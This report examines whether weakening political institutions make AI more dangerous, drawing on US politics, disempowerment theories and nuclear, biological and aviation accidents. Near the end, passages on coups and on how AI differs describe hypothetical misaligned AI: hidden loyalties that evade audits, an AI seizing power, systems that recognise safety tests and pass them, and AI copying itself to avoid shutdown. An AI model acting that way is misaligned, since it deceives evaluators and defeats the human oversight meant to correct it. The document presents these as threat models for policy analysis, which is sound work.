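This feeling has changed policy on data centres. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned or paused construction. In July New York's governor stopped issuing state permits for the largest data centres. The same month, a US House committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill that would make data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. According to Mother Jones' *The single most toxic issue in the midterms* (2026), Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had invited the industry to his state but, while running for re-election, announced steps that amount to a moratorium. Polarisation did not prevent agreement in any of these cases.

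However, a rule about electricity bills does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous behaviour, and people who object to noise and water use may lose interest once a company moves the project elsewhere. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance, a political group allied with the Democrats, thinks the anger is about more than these local effects. She tells Holzman in *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers* that her group's research found that people objected most to data centres built specifically for AI, and that they were also asking who gets to make the choices. Her group wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, so its findings need independent confirmation, but they suggest that some supporters of local bans could also back rules on AI itself.

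### The midterms and the veto

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking seven Senate seats from the Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026), which uses Associated Press race calls. The new Congress meets in January. Voters were mainly angry about the cost of living and corruption, and Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, so the result is not a mandate for any particular AI law.

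The election bears on institutional decline because it has given the opposition the power to restrain and investigate the executive. Congress's failure to do so was a large part of the fall in the American democracy rating in 2025. Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP Voter Poll wanted Congress to place more checks on Trump.

Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. On 4 November, Democrats and their allies had 54 Senate seats with two races undecided, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Wiblin later put them at 56 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats. The table uses his figures and assumes that every Democrat votes for the bill.

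| Hurdle | Votes needed | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Veto override in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |
| Veto override in the House | 290 of 435 | up to 40 |

If the Democrats ended with only 54 senators, they would need 6 Republicans to overcome a filibuster and 13 to override a veto.

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, because Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn already want action. A veto by Trump is the larger obstacle. He said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals". If almost 80 per cent of Republican voters want AI safety rules, a veto would put Trump at odds with his supporters. But few voters rank AI among their main concerns, so Republican members of Congress may risk more by opposing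 Trump than by opposing the rules.

Congress has some ways around a veto. Wiblin suggests adding money for CAISI to a bill that funds the government or the armed forces, which a president cannot easily veto. He also expects wide support for narrower measures, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft by China. Committees can summon AI executives without the president's agreement, although planned inquiries into the Justice Department and the Trump family's businesses will also take up their time.

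The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials whose views on AI it dislikes. That power could strengthen oversight, but it could also weaken it. If the parties can't agree on nominees, agencies like CISA might go even longer without a confirmed director.

More ambitious bills already exist. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules were in place and create a cabinet-level agency. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that Sanders renewed his call for a ban after the election, when Meta's chief AI officer warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems.

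Wiblin guesses that Congress will not override a veto on strong rules until another incident shocks people at least as much as the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation did. Many of the legislators who then took up the subject would know little about it, and voters might be angry enough to welcome anything that hurt AI companies. Distrust of the companies would make it easier to pass a law in the weeks after such an incident, but it would also make a good law harder to design. Wiblin therefore wants people to draft legislation now. He expects campaigners to unite behind a ban on superintelligence because it is easy to explain. Monitoring agents during testing is harder to explain, but it would have dealt more directly with the Hugging Face break-in.

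## Is AI weakening institutions, rather than the reverse?

The fights over data centres are an example of AI changing politics. The claim that institutional decline makes AI more dangerous depends on the reverse effect, of institutions on AI. These effects are easy to confuse because either one would make weak institutions and dangerous AI appear together.

### Three causal pictures

Institutional decline may be making AI more dangerous, AI may be causing the decline, or a third factor may be causing both. The most likely third factors are concentrated wealth and rivalry between great powers. Each explanation implies something different about the timing of these changes and about what happens in places with little AI.

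| Explanation | Timing | Places with little AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decline raises AI risk | Institutions weaken first, and failures to control AI follow | Institutions may weaken there too, but this adds little danger, because there are no frontier developers to oversee |
| AI causes decline | AI spreads first, and institutions weaken afterwards | Institutions hold up better than in places that use AI heavily |
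| A confounder drives both | Wealth concentrates or rivalry grows first, and the other two follow in either order | Institutions weaken wherever the confounder is strong, with or without AI |

The American record suggests that AI was not the original cause of institutional decline. Most of the fall in trust in government had happened by 1980, and the country's democracy rating fell during Trump's first term, before ChatGPT existed. AI was already sorting social media feeds before ChatGPT, so it might explain some of the decline in the 2010s, but it can't explain a loss of trust that began in the 1960s.

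The geographic pattern doesn't fit this explanation well either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million worldwide, yet no other country's V-Dem rating fell as steeply as America's in 2025. If using chatbots quickly damaged institutions, the damage should have been more widespread. A slow effect could still be too small to show up in a single year.

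Concentrated wealth is harder to rule out. Companies that can afford to train frontier models can also afford to lobby against rules on them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) traces the American AI industry back to decades of government research spending and tax relief, which helped create a few dominant technology companies. By this account, the same policies produced both the technology and the companies' political influence.

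Inequality could also weaken the state directly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) draws on the work of Peter Turchin, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to explain how. As inequality rises, more people compete for elite positions than can get them. Those who miss out turn against the system and find support among a public that feels left behind. The resulting conflict makes it harder for the state to act. AI could widen inequality, but inequality can also grow without it.

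Rivalry between states could work similarly, because a government that fears a rival may both speed up AI development and demand more power for itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively single out tension between states for further research because it affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram. They mostly discuss AI as a cause of that tension, but the United States and China also have other reasons to distrust each other.

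Comparing countries with similar inequality but different amounts of AI would help separate these explanations. The main accounts in which AI weakens institutions rely mostly on proposed mechanisms and historical parallels instead.

### Damage through information and surveillance

Social media companies use AI to choose posts that hold people's attention, and posts that make people angry do this well. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this polarises the public and makes it harder for legislatures to agree on urgent problems, including the dangers of AI. Fake images and recordings make things worse, partly because a politician caught on a genuine recording can call it a fake.

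AI also makes it cheaper for governments to watch people. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe partnerships between Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, and more than 2,000 American police departments. Surveillance like this can increase state capacity while weakening the public's ability to resist the state, so AI could damage the checks on a government without making it less competent.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen document examples of some of the steps. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used Facebook's algorithms to gather large groups of like-minded users and prepare them for disinformation. But they don't estimate how strongly one step leads to the next, and they call conclusions about the relative size of the effects "speculative at best". Bales, who also worries about disinformation, thinks such campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

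The volume of AI-generated text may be a more immediate problem. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives the example of a public consultation. Officials often treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares and knows something about the subject. Once anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, officials can misjudge what the public wants even if every letter is honest. Making the AI better behaved would not help, because each letter is harmless on its own.

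The draft opens with the example of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the state's presidential primary. The calls show that deceiving voters has become cheap, but not that the deception changed the result or left the state less able to run an election.

### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of slower damage. It starts from the premise that governments and economies serve people reasonably well because people can deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because neither can run without people. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its decisions, and soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

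AI could remove the second reason, and the first would then weaken as well:

1. Companies and governments replace people with AI because it is cheaper or faster, and those that hold back lose out to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a source of income and tax, so workers and taxpayers lose bargaining power.
3. The state has less reason to educate people, consult them or protect their rights.
4. Whoever profits from AI uses the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

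Kulveit and colleagues compare the outcome to "rentier states", which live on income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens as a result. They also argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could backfire. People would keep their standard of living but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and each one could be doing what its owner asked. The result could be a lasting loss of human control without any misaligned AI, which is not the kind of catastrophe this report is about. Weakened institutions alone would not amount to such a loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term permanent disempowerment for cases in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country that can still vote out its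 government has not reached that point, even if its agencies work badly.

The rentier states are real cases, but their governments relied on oil, so they support the claim about AI only by analogy. The account's own figures suggest that the process has barely started. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. While that share holds, workers' economic importance can't have collapsed, so such a collapse can't explain the institutional decline of 2025. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed research on why democracies arose and lasted, and likewise concluded that large-scale automation and rising inequality threaten them most, but this too depends on forecasts of what AI will do.

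Sharma and colleagues provide some of the few direct measurements available, though they studied individuals rather than institutions. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for exchanges that could leave a person with false beliefs, or in which the person handed moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

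In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may only reflect a change in which users submitted ratings. Users also rated these cases higher than average, which supports the idea that people may welcome a loss of influence. Two of the paper's authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, and others work at Anthropic. The evidence concerns individuals, such as people who let Claude script their love letters, and their situation is very different from that of a parliament letting it write laws.

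### Crises that pile up

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse. Society weakens partly because failures spread, as when one failed power station overloads the others on the grid.

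Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and hacked household devices are attacking power grids. Research on power grids and financial markets supports the general point that small failures can spread. But we can't infer from it how much damage a political system can take, and Kasirzadeh leaves the critical thresholds for another study.

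Bales uses the term "polycrisis" for a similar situation, in which several harms from AI together do more damage than they would separately. A wave of cyberattacks, for example, could use up the staff and money a government needs to deal with mass unemployment, much as Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Disinformation could prevent agreement on what to do, and rich people who can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes might see little need to act.

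Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately focuses on what could go wrong. For instance, he sets aside the possibility that AI will help defenders against cyberattacks more than attackers. His argument therefore leaves open whether AI will weaken institutions on balance.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their scenarios society moves towards disaster with little serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. The local bans on data centres are a small example. Such resistance may not be enough to prevent disaster, but a forecast that leaves it out will probably overstate the danger.

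### Decline that came before AI

Another objection is that these accounts start too late. Kulveit and colleagues begin with institutions that are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they add that this is far from complete. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) likewise describes people losing the skills to make decisions after institutions delegate those decisions to AI, until eventually nobody can challenge the results. But institutions may have been failing already, and that may be why they will hand decisions to AI so quickly.

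An agency that has lost half its staff has a strong reason to let AI handle its backlog. It also has fewer people to notice the AI's mistakes, and a legislature that rarely investigates won't notice them either. The agency would come to depend on AI faster than a healthy one, and would find it harder to stop.

Some of the institutional weaknesses certainly came before AI was widely used. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority of American citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. The share of American adults in the lowest bands of a literacy survey rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and chatbots were not widely available for most of that time.

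Neither finding fully supports the objection. Gilens and Page describe how unequal American politics was over two decades, which doesn't show that it was getting worse. Poor reading makes it harder for people to follow a debate about AI, but it doesn't measure whether a regulator works. This evidence better fits the more cautious view of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues that political influence was already unequal and AI can make it more so.

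The objection's most important claim, that weak institutions adopt AI faster and less carefully, is still untested. Researchers could test it by comparing government offices that lost many staff in 2025 with similar offices that did not. If the claim is right, the offices that lost staff should have handed more decisions to AI and checked fewer of those decisions.

### Why a feedback loop is hard to measure

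Causation could run in both directions at once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that AI may weaken the institutions that have to make it safe. If it did, those institutions would control AI less well, and AI would then damage them more.

Suppose, for illustration, that each point of institutional decline adds half a point of harm from AI, and each point of harm adds 0.4 points of decline. A scandal unrelated to AI then causes 10 points of decline. That leads to 5 points of harm, which cause 2 more points of decline, which cause 1 more point of harm, and so on. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2), so the totals level off at 12.5 points of decline and 6.25 points of harm. If the product of the two effects were 1 or more, both totals would keep growing without limit.

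An observer could not work out the causes from the final figures alone. The totals would be the same if AI had caused 6.25 points of harm on its own, each point had produced two points of decline, and decline had no effect on AI. Repairing institutions would make AI safer in the first case but not in this one.

Knowing whether AI or institutional decline came first would only partly show which caused the other, because people react to AI before it arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might likewise turn against a government before they lose any work. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about employers, who may stop training people for tasks they expect to automate. So even if institutions declined before AI arrived, AI could still be a cause.

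The best evidence would come from an institutional change with causes unrelated to AI. The midterm elections come close, since AI was not voters' main concern. If the new Congress investigates more and developers then handle their models more safely, that would be some evidence that institutions affect AI risk, though weak because technical progress and new state laws will also be changing developers' behaviour.

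### Coups and takeovers

Writers on AI and political decline often conflate a misaligned AI taking control for its own ends with people seizing power using AI that obeys them. Weak checks on power bear directly on the second outcome, as Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains.

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways that AI much more capable than today's could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace people with AI systems loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would keep when other institutions, including the army, adopted them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

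In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces government staff with AI systems that put his instructions first. The press objects, officials resign, and the courts let him go ahead. Stronger courts could have stopped him, so the scenario depends on the kind of decline that American democracy ratings measure. But such a coup requires AI that obeys him, and good alignment would make it easier.

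A coup could end in an AI takeover only if the AI systems were misaligned without the plotters knowing it, since plotters would probably not use a system that was obviously misaligned. Forethought expects that such a coup might well succeed until the AI seized power for itself.

Weaker checks would have a smaller effect on the risk of AI takeover than on the risk of coups, because not every AI-enabled coup would rely on AI that later takes over. Suppose weaker checks raised the chance of an AI-enabled coup from 2 to 4 per cent, and one in ten such coups relied on AI that later took over. The chance of a coup would rise by two percentage points, but the chance of a takeover by this route would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

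The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Plotters have strong reason to make sure their AI obeys them, but they also have to work in secret, with few people to check the system. Anyone who hides a loyalty in an AI must get it past audits meant to find hidden aims, and an audit that misses the loyalty might also miss an unintended aim.

Weak institutions could also help a misaligned AI without any coup. Bales argues that if people had already handed AI much of the power in society, it would need less ability to take the rest and would risk less by trying. Bales also argues that a society in crisis would be slower to recognise the attempt and agree on how to stop it. Bales has in mind a crisis caused by AI, but this second argument would apply whatever had weakened the institutions.

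## What do accidents with other technologies show, and how much carries over to AI?

Nobody has yet had to recognise and stop an attempted AI takeover, so the idea that a society in crisis would do it badly is untested. But researchers have compared how countries with strong and weak institutions cope with earthquakes, floods and industrial accidents, and official inquiries have examined the worst accidents in detail.

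### Deaths after a natural disaster

Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied yearly deaths from disasters in 73 nations between 1980 and 2002. Fewer people died in richer nations, although these nations did not have fewer disasters. Democracies and nations with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

In 2010 a magnitude 7 earthquake killed at least tens of thousands of people in Haiti, while one of the same magnitude in New Zealand killed nobody. Differences in construction are one likely reason. *Corruption kills* (Ambraseys and Bilham, 2011) points out that each stage of building hides the one before, so a builder can leave out expensive parts of the structure and bribe an inspector to ignore the omission.

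Poor countries also tend to be corrupt, which makes it hard to separate the effects of poverty and corruption on earthquake deaths. Ambraseys and Bilham therefore used income per head to predict how corrupt each country would be. About 83 per cent of deaths from buildings collapsing in earthquakes over the previous 30 years occurred in countries that were more corrupt than predicted.

That figure has to be compared with the share of people exposed to strong earthquakes who live in unusually corrupt countries. If that share were also 83 per cent, corruption might have made no difference. Ambraseys and Bilham concede that they cannot fully separate corruption from poverty and that their figures have "no predictive value".

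*Corruption Kills*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Cevik and Jalles (2023), comes closer to measuring the effect of decline. It covers 135 countries from 1980 to 2020, although missing data limited some calculations to 88 countries. It compares each country with itself in other years and finds that deaths from natural disasters were higher in the year after a country's corruption rating was worse. Because of this method, permanent differences between countries, such as geography, cannot explain the result.

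Cevik and Jalles write that the gap between the least and most corrupt countries implies a sixfold difference in deaths. But their main estimate, read in the usual way, seems to imply only about 2 per cent more deaths for each point on a corruption scale from 0 to 6, or about 13 per cent more across the whole scale.

Most frontier developers work in rich countries, where Cevik and Jalles found no significant effect of corruption on deaths. Their estimate for those countries was almost as large as the one for all countries together, but too imprecise to rule out zero, so it doesn't show whether corruption increases deaths there.

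Cevik and Jalles also tested a rating of government stability, which covers a government's ability to carry out its programme and stay in office, and found no significant link with deaths. The quality of the civil service did have a link, though only by a lenient statistical test. The direction of that link is also unclear, because they say they scored the ratings so that higher numbers meant more risk, but they interpret the result as if higher numbers meant better government.

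### How often accidents happen

Governments don't cause earthquakes, so these studies are about how much harm follows a shock. The equivalent step for AI is containment. The other two steps towards a catastrophe, building a dangerous system and failing to catch it, are more like causing an industrial accident.

In *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, Yamamura (2011) counted industrial, transport and similar disasters between 1984 and 2008. The more corrupt countries averaged 2.58 disasters a year, compared with 1.17 in the less corrupt ones. Corruption could make disasters more frequent by letting unqualified people buy licences, or by leading officials to spend on new construction, where bribes are easier to collect, instead of maintenance.

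Some of that gap comes from differences in wealth, population and industry. After adjusting for these and comparing each country with itself over time, Yamamura still found fewer disasters when corruption was lower. A one-point improvement on a six-point scale was associated with about 9 per cent fewer disasters on one corruption rating and about 20 per cent on another.

Yamamura also tried to rule out reverse causation and confounders by predicting each country's corruption from the origin of its legal system and its share of Catholics. This made the estimated effect seven to ten times as large as in a comparable calculation without this step. But the method works only if legal origin and religion affect accidents through corruption alone. Legal traditions also shape how courts treat negligent companies, which could affect accidents directly, so the smaller estimates are safer to rely on.

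The count of disasters may also be skewed because it comes from EM-DAT, an international database that generally includes an accident only if it passes a threshold of harm, such as ten deaths. A country with good emergency services could therefore appear to have fewer accidents when it is only better at saving people. Yamamura's results are still the most direct statistical evidence here that worse institutions make dangerous technology fail more often.

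But corruption is a narrow measure, and none of the next four accidents depended on a bribe. They show in more detail what went wrong inside the institutions.

### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military microbiology facility. More than a decade after the outbreak, Meselson and colleagues interviewed survivors and victims' families and mapped where patients had been during the day. Of the 66 patients they could place, 60 had probably been in a narrow strip running south from the facility. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April, two days before the first recorded illness.

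Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy chief of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives a similar account and adds that the machines ran for several hours without the filter.

Any laboratory could make that mistake, but secrecy made it deadlier. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military did not even tell local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and Meselson and colleagues' case list shows that at least 27 of the 66 people who died fell ill after that date.

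The city had the capacity to respond. It set aside hospital wards, burned uninspected meat at checkpoints and vaccinated roughly 47,000 people. Medical teams also gave antibiotics to patients' households. If the doctors had known the spores were airborne, they could have offered antibiotics to everyone who lived or worked downwind.

The Soviet Union had a reason to hide the leak, because a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons and it still ran a large weapons programme behind a civilian cover story, as the National Security Archive describes. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that military researchers had caused the epidemic, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. He had been the region's chief Communist Party official at the time of the epidemic.

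### Chernobyl, 1986

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 had a flaw that its designers knew about. Its control rods, which operators pushed into the core to stop the reactor, had graphite sections that could briefly raise the power as they went in. Engineers had noticed the effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told other plants that changes would follow, but he did not make them, and the plants did not add his interim precautions to their operating instructions.

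Soviet officials first put most of the blame for the Chernobyl accident on the operators, who had broken rules while running a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, largely accepted this explanation in 1986. The group revised its account in 1992, giving much more weight to the reactor's design. It found a poor safety culture among the plant's staff and among Soviet designers and regulators.

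Secrecy continued after the explosion. The authorities took about a day and a half to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat and told the public about the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely.

The accident also damaged the state. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader at the time, wrote in 2006 that Chernobyl was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet Union's collapse. Someone who knew only that a major accident happened around the time a state was failing could easily get the causation backwards.

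### Fukushima, 2011

Japan in 2011 was a rich democracy with a capable civil service. It had gone through five prime ministers in less than five years, but each had taken office lawfully. On 11 March a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres. It did not build defences against a wave that high, and it gave the regulator this figure only four days before the 2011 disaster. In 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that the accident was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

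The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission also reported that in the 1990s a government safety body considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of power, and asked the companies to write the justification for not preparing.

Economists call it regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, since officials may depend on a company for information or hope to work there later. An agency that also has to promote an industry has a reason to avoid finding faults in it. A captured agency can fail to protect the public even if it has plenty of staff and a secure legal basis.

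### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing developed the 737 MAX quickly to compete with a new Airbus model. It added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

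The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had approved the design. The law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to the manufacturer's employees. In a September 2020 report, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew of problems and did not report them.

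The Lion Air crash was a warning incident. Weeks later, FAA analysts estimated that as many as 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the Ethiopian crash, and many other countries grounded it before the FAA did.

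Most of the certification work took place between 2012 and early 2017, before America's democracy rating fell during Trump's first term, so democratic decline is a poor explanation for it.

### Disorder, secrecy or capture

| Accident | Political setting | Disorder | Secrecy | Regulator too close to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | Stable one-party state | Not a cause | Main fault in the response | The military controlled the site |
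| Chernobyl | Stable one-party state | Not a cause | Major fault before and after | The state built, ran and regulated the plant |
| Fukushima | Stable democracy | Not a cause | Contributed | Main fault |
| 737 MAX | Stable democracy | Not a cause | Major fault | Major fault |

Political instability caused none of the four accidents, so stability alone was not enough to prevent them. The Soviet cases support the concern about weak checks on power, since no court, newspaper or legislature could force the military or the reactor's designers to disclose what they knew. But the Soviet Union had never had such checks, so its accidents don't show how dangerous it is for a country to lose them.

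Democracy made a clearer difference after the accidents. Inquiries in Japan and the United States published damning reports within about a year and a half. Japan then set up a more independent nuclear regulator, and Congress tightened the rules on delegating checks to manufacturers. The truth about Sverdlovsk came out 13 years later, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

### Why AI may be different

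These accidents are well known because they ended badly, so a list of them cannot show how often the same faults do no harm. If nine in ten regulators were close to their industries, about nine in ten accidents would happen under such a regulator even if closeness made no difference. The Onagawa nuclear plant was nearer to the centre of the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, while the FAA was delegating checks to manufacturers. The list also leaves out periods of disorder that ended safely, such as the Soviet collapse of 1991, when no nuclear weapon went off.

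A fair test would compare many regulators, including those that had no disaster. Yamamura's study does something like this for corruption, but it compares countries, and a catastrophe from misaligned AI could affect all of them. Suppose two countries host frontier developers, with a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe starting in one and a 4 per cent chance in the other. Everyone in the world then faces a risk of about 5.9 per cent. If the safer country cut its chance from 2 to 1 per cent, the risk to its citizens would fall only to about 5 per cent. A study comparing deaths by country might find no benefit from good institutions, because people in well-run countries would die too.

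A failure of American oversight of the 737 MAX killed people on flights in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Other countries could at least ban the aircraft from their airspace, but it would be much harder to keep out an AI system that could reach their computers over the internet.

Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could fix the cause before the next one. After a lasting loss of human control over AI, nobody could do that. The democracies' advantage in learning from accidents would therefore help with AI only if smaller incidents came first and people acted on them. The break-ins of 2026 gave people that opportunity, but we cannot infer from the history of aviation whether every dangerous behaviour will first appear in an incident that people survive.

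Software also spreads faster than hardware. Airlines had fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX jets in service in March 2019, and regulators knew where they were. A copied AI model could run on machines that nobody has identified. But software's speed also helps the people responding, as long as the developer controls every copy. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it at once, as happened when Anthropic's Mythos and Fable went offline in June 2026.

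Institutional decline could also do damage sooner with AI than with buildings, because a badly tested AI agent can cause harm within days. A badly inspected building may stand for decades before an earthquake tests it, which is why Ambraseys and Bilham note that the corruption that matters is from the time of construction.

The largest difference is that a misaligned AI might act against the people trying to stop it. Anthrax spores and MCAS could not deliberately hide their dangers from inspectors. A capable AI system might pass its safety tests because it recognised them as tests, or copy itself before anyone switched it off. An honest company and an independent regulator could then both miss the danger, so good institutions might help less than they do with aircraft. But weak institutions would also be more dangerous, because an AI trying to get round its controls would find weaknesses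 that an accident would expose only by chance. We cannot tell from past accidents which effect would be larger.

### What still applies

Because of these differences, the numbers can't be carried over to AI. Yamamura's figure of 9 to 20 per cent per point of corruption describes train crashes and factory explosions. The warning about relying on stability applies better to AI, because examples of stable states that failed are enough to support it, even if the cases were chosen for their bad outcomes. A country could have calm politics and still oversee its AI companies badly.

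The case for independent checking also applies to AI. Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, and under the White House Accord each AI company picks its own auditor. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to overlook problems, and is even less likely to catch them if the AI system might deceive its testers. Independent auditors would also need enough information, which Sverdlovsk's doctors lacked even though they had no stake in the weapons programme.

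People who have to contain an accident need to know what they are dealing with. For AI, they include government officials and the security staff of other companies, hospitals and power grids. They would not see reports that a regulator keeps to itself. A developer could tell them the technical signs of an escaped agent without publishing details that would help others build a dangerous system.

Regulators also have to act on the information they get. The FAA had a written estimate of up to 15 more crashes and still let the 737 MAX fly. An AI regulator could decide in advance which test results or incidents would require a developer to stop, so that it would not first face the question under pressure from a company losing money.

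## Could instability lower the risk instead?

Weak institutions can make a dangerous technology harder to control, but they may also delay its arrival. Frontier AI needs enormous investment, scarce engineers, advanced chips and reliable power. If political instability cut off any of these, developers would build dangerous systems later, and researchers would have more time to learn how to make them safe. A stable, capable state could use the same resources to build dangerous systems sooner. If effects like these outweighed the harm to oversight, institutional decline would lower the overall risk.

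### Unstable countries invest and grow less

Economists have good evidence that political instability slows economic growth. *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Özler and colleagues, 1996) studied 113 countries between 1950 and 1982 and found that growth was significantly lower in countries and periods where the government was more likely to fall. Because slow growth can itself bring a government down, the paper estimated the two effects together. Its explanation is that investors don't know what the next government will tax or forbid, so they wait or take their money abroad.

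Alesina and colleagues' measure includes lawful changes of government as well as coups, so it is broader than the political instability that worries writers on AI. In the 1992 version of the paper, they also counted only irregular transfers of power and changes of the ruling party or coalition. With this narrower measure, the link with slow growth was more than twice as strong in a simple comparison across countries. But John Londregan and Keith Poole, who used similar methods to study coups, had found no such effect on growth, so the result depends partly on which other variables the model includes.

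Research on policy uncertainty is more relevant to a rich democracy. Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index by counting articles in ten American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress" or "regulation". A rise in the index equal to that from 2005–06 to 2011–12 foreshadowed a fall in investment of about 6 per cent. They caution that the link may not be causal, because policy also responds to the economy.

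Political drama does not always create this kind of uncertainty. The index did not jump during the government shutdowns of 1995 and 1996, because only 1 per cent of the articles about them mentioned both the economy and uncertainty. Firms also make up some of the lost investment later, because they postpone projects that would be costly to undo until the uncertainty passes.

### AI companies kept spending

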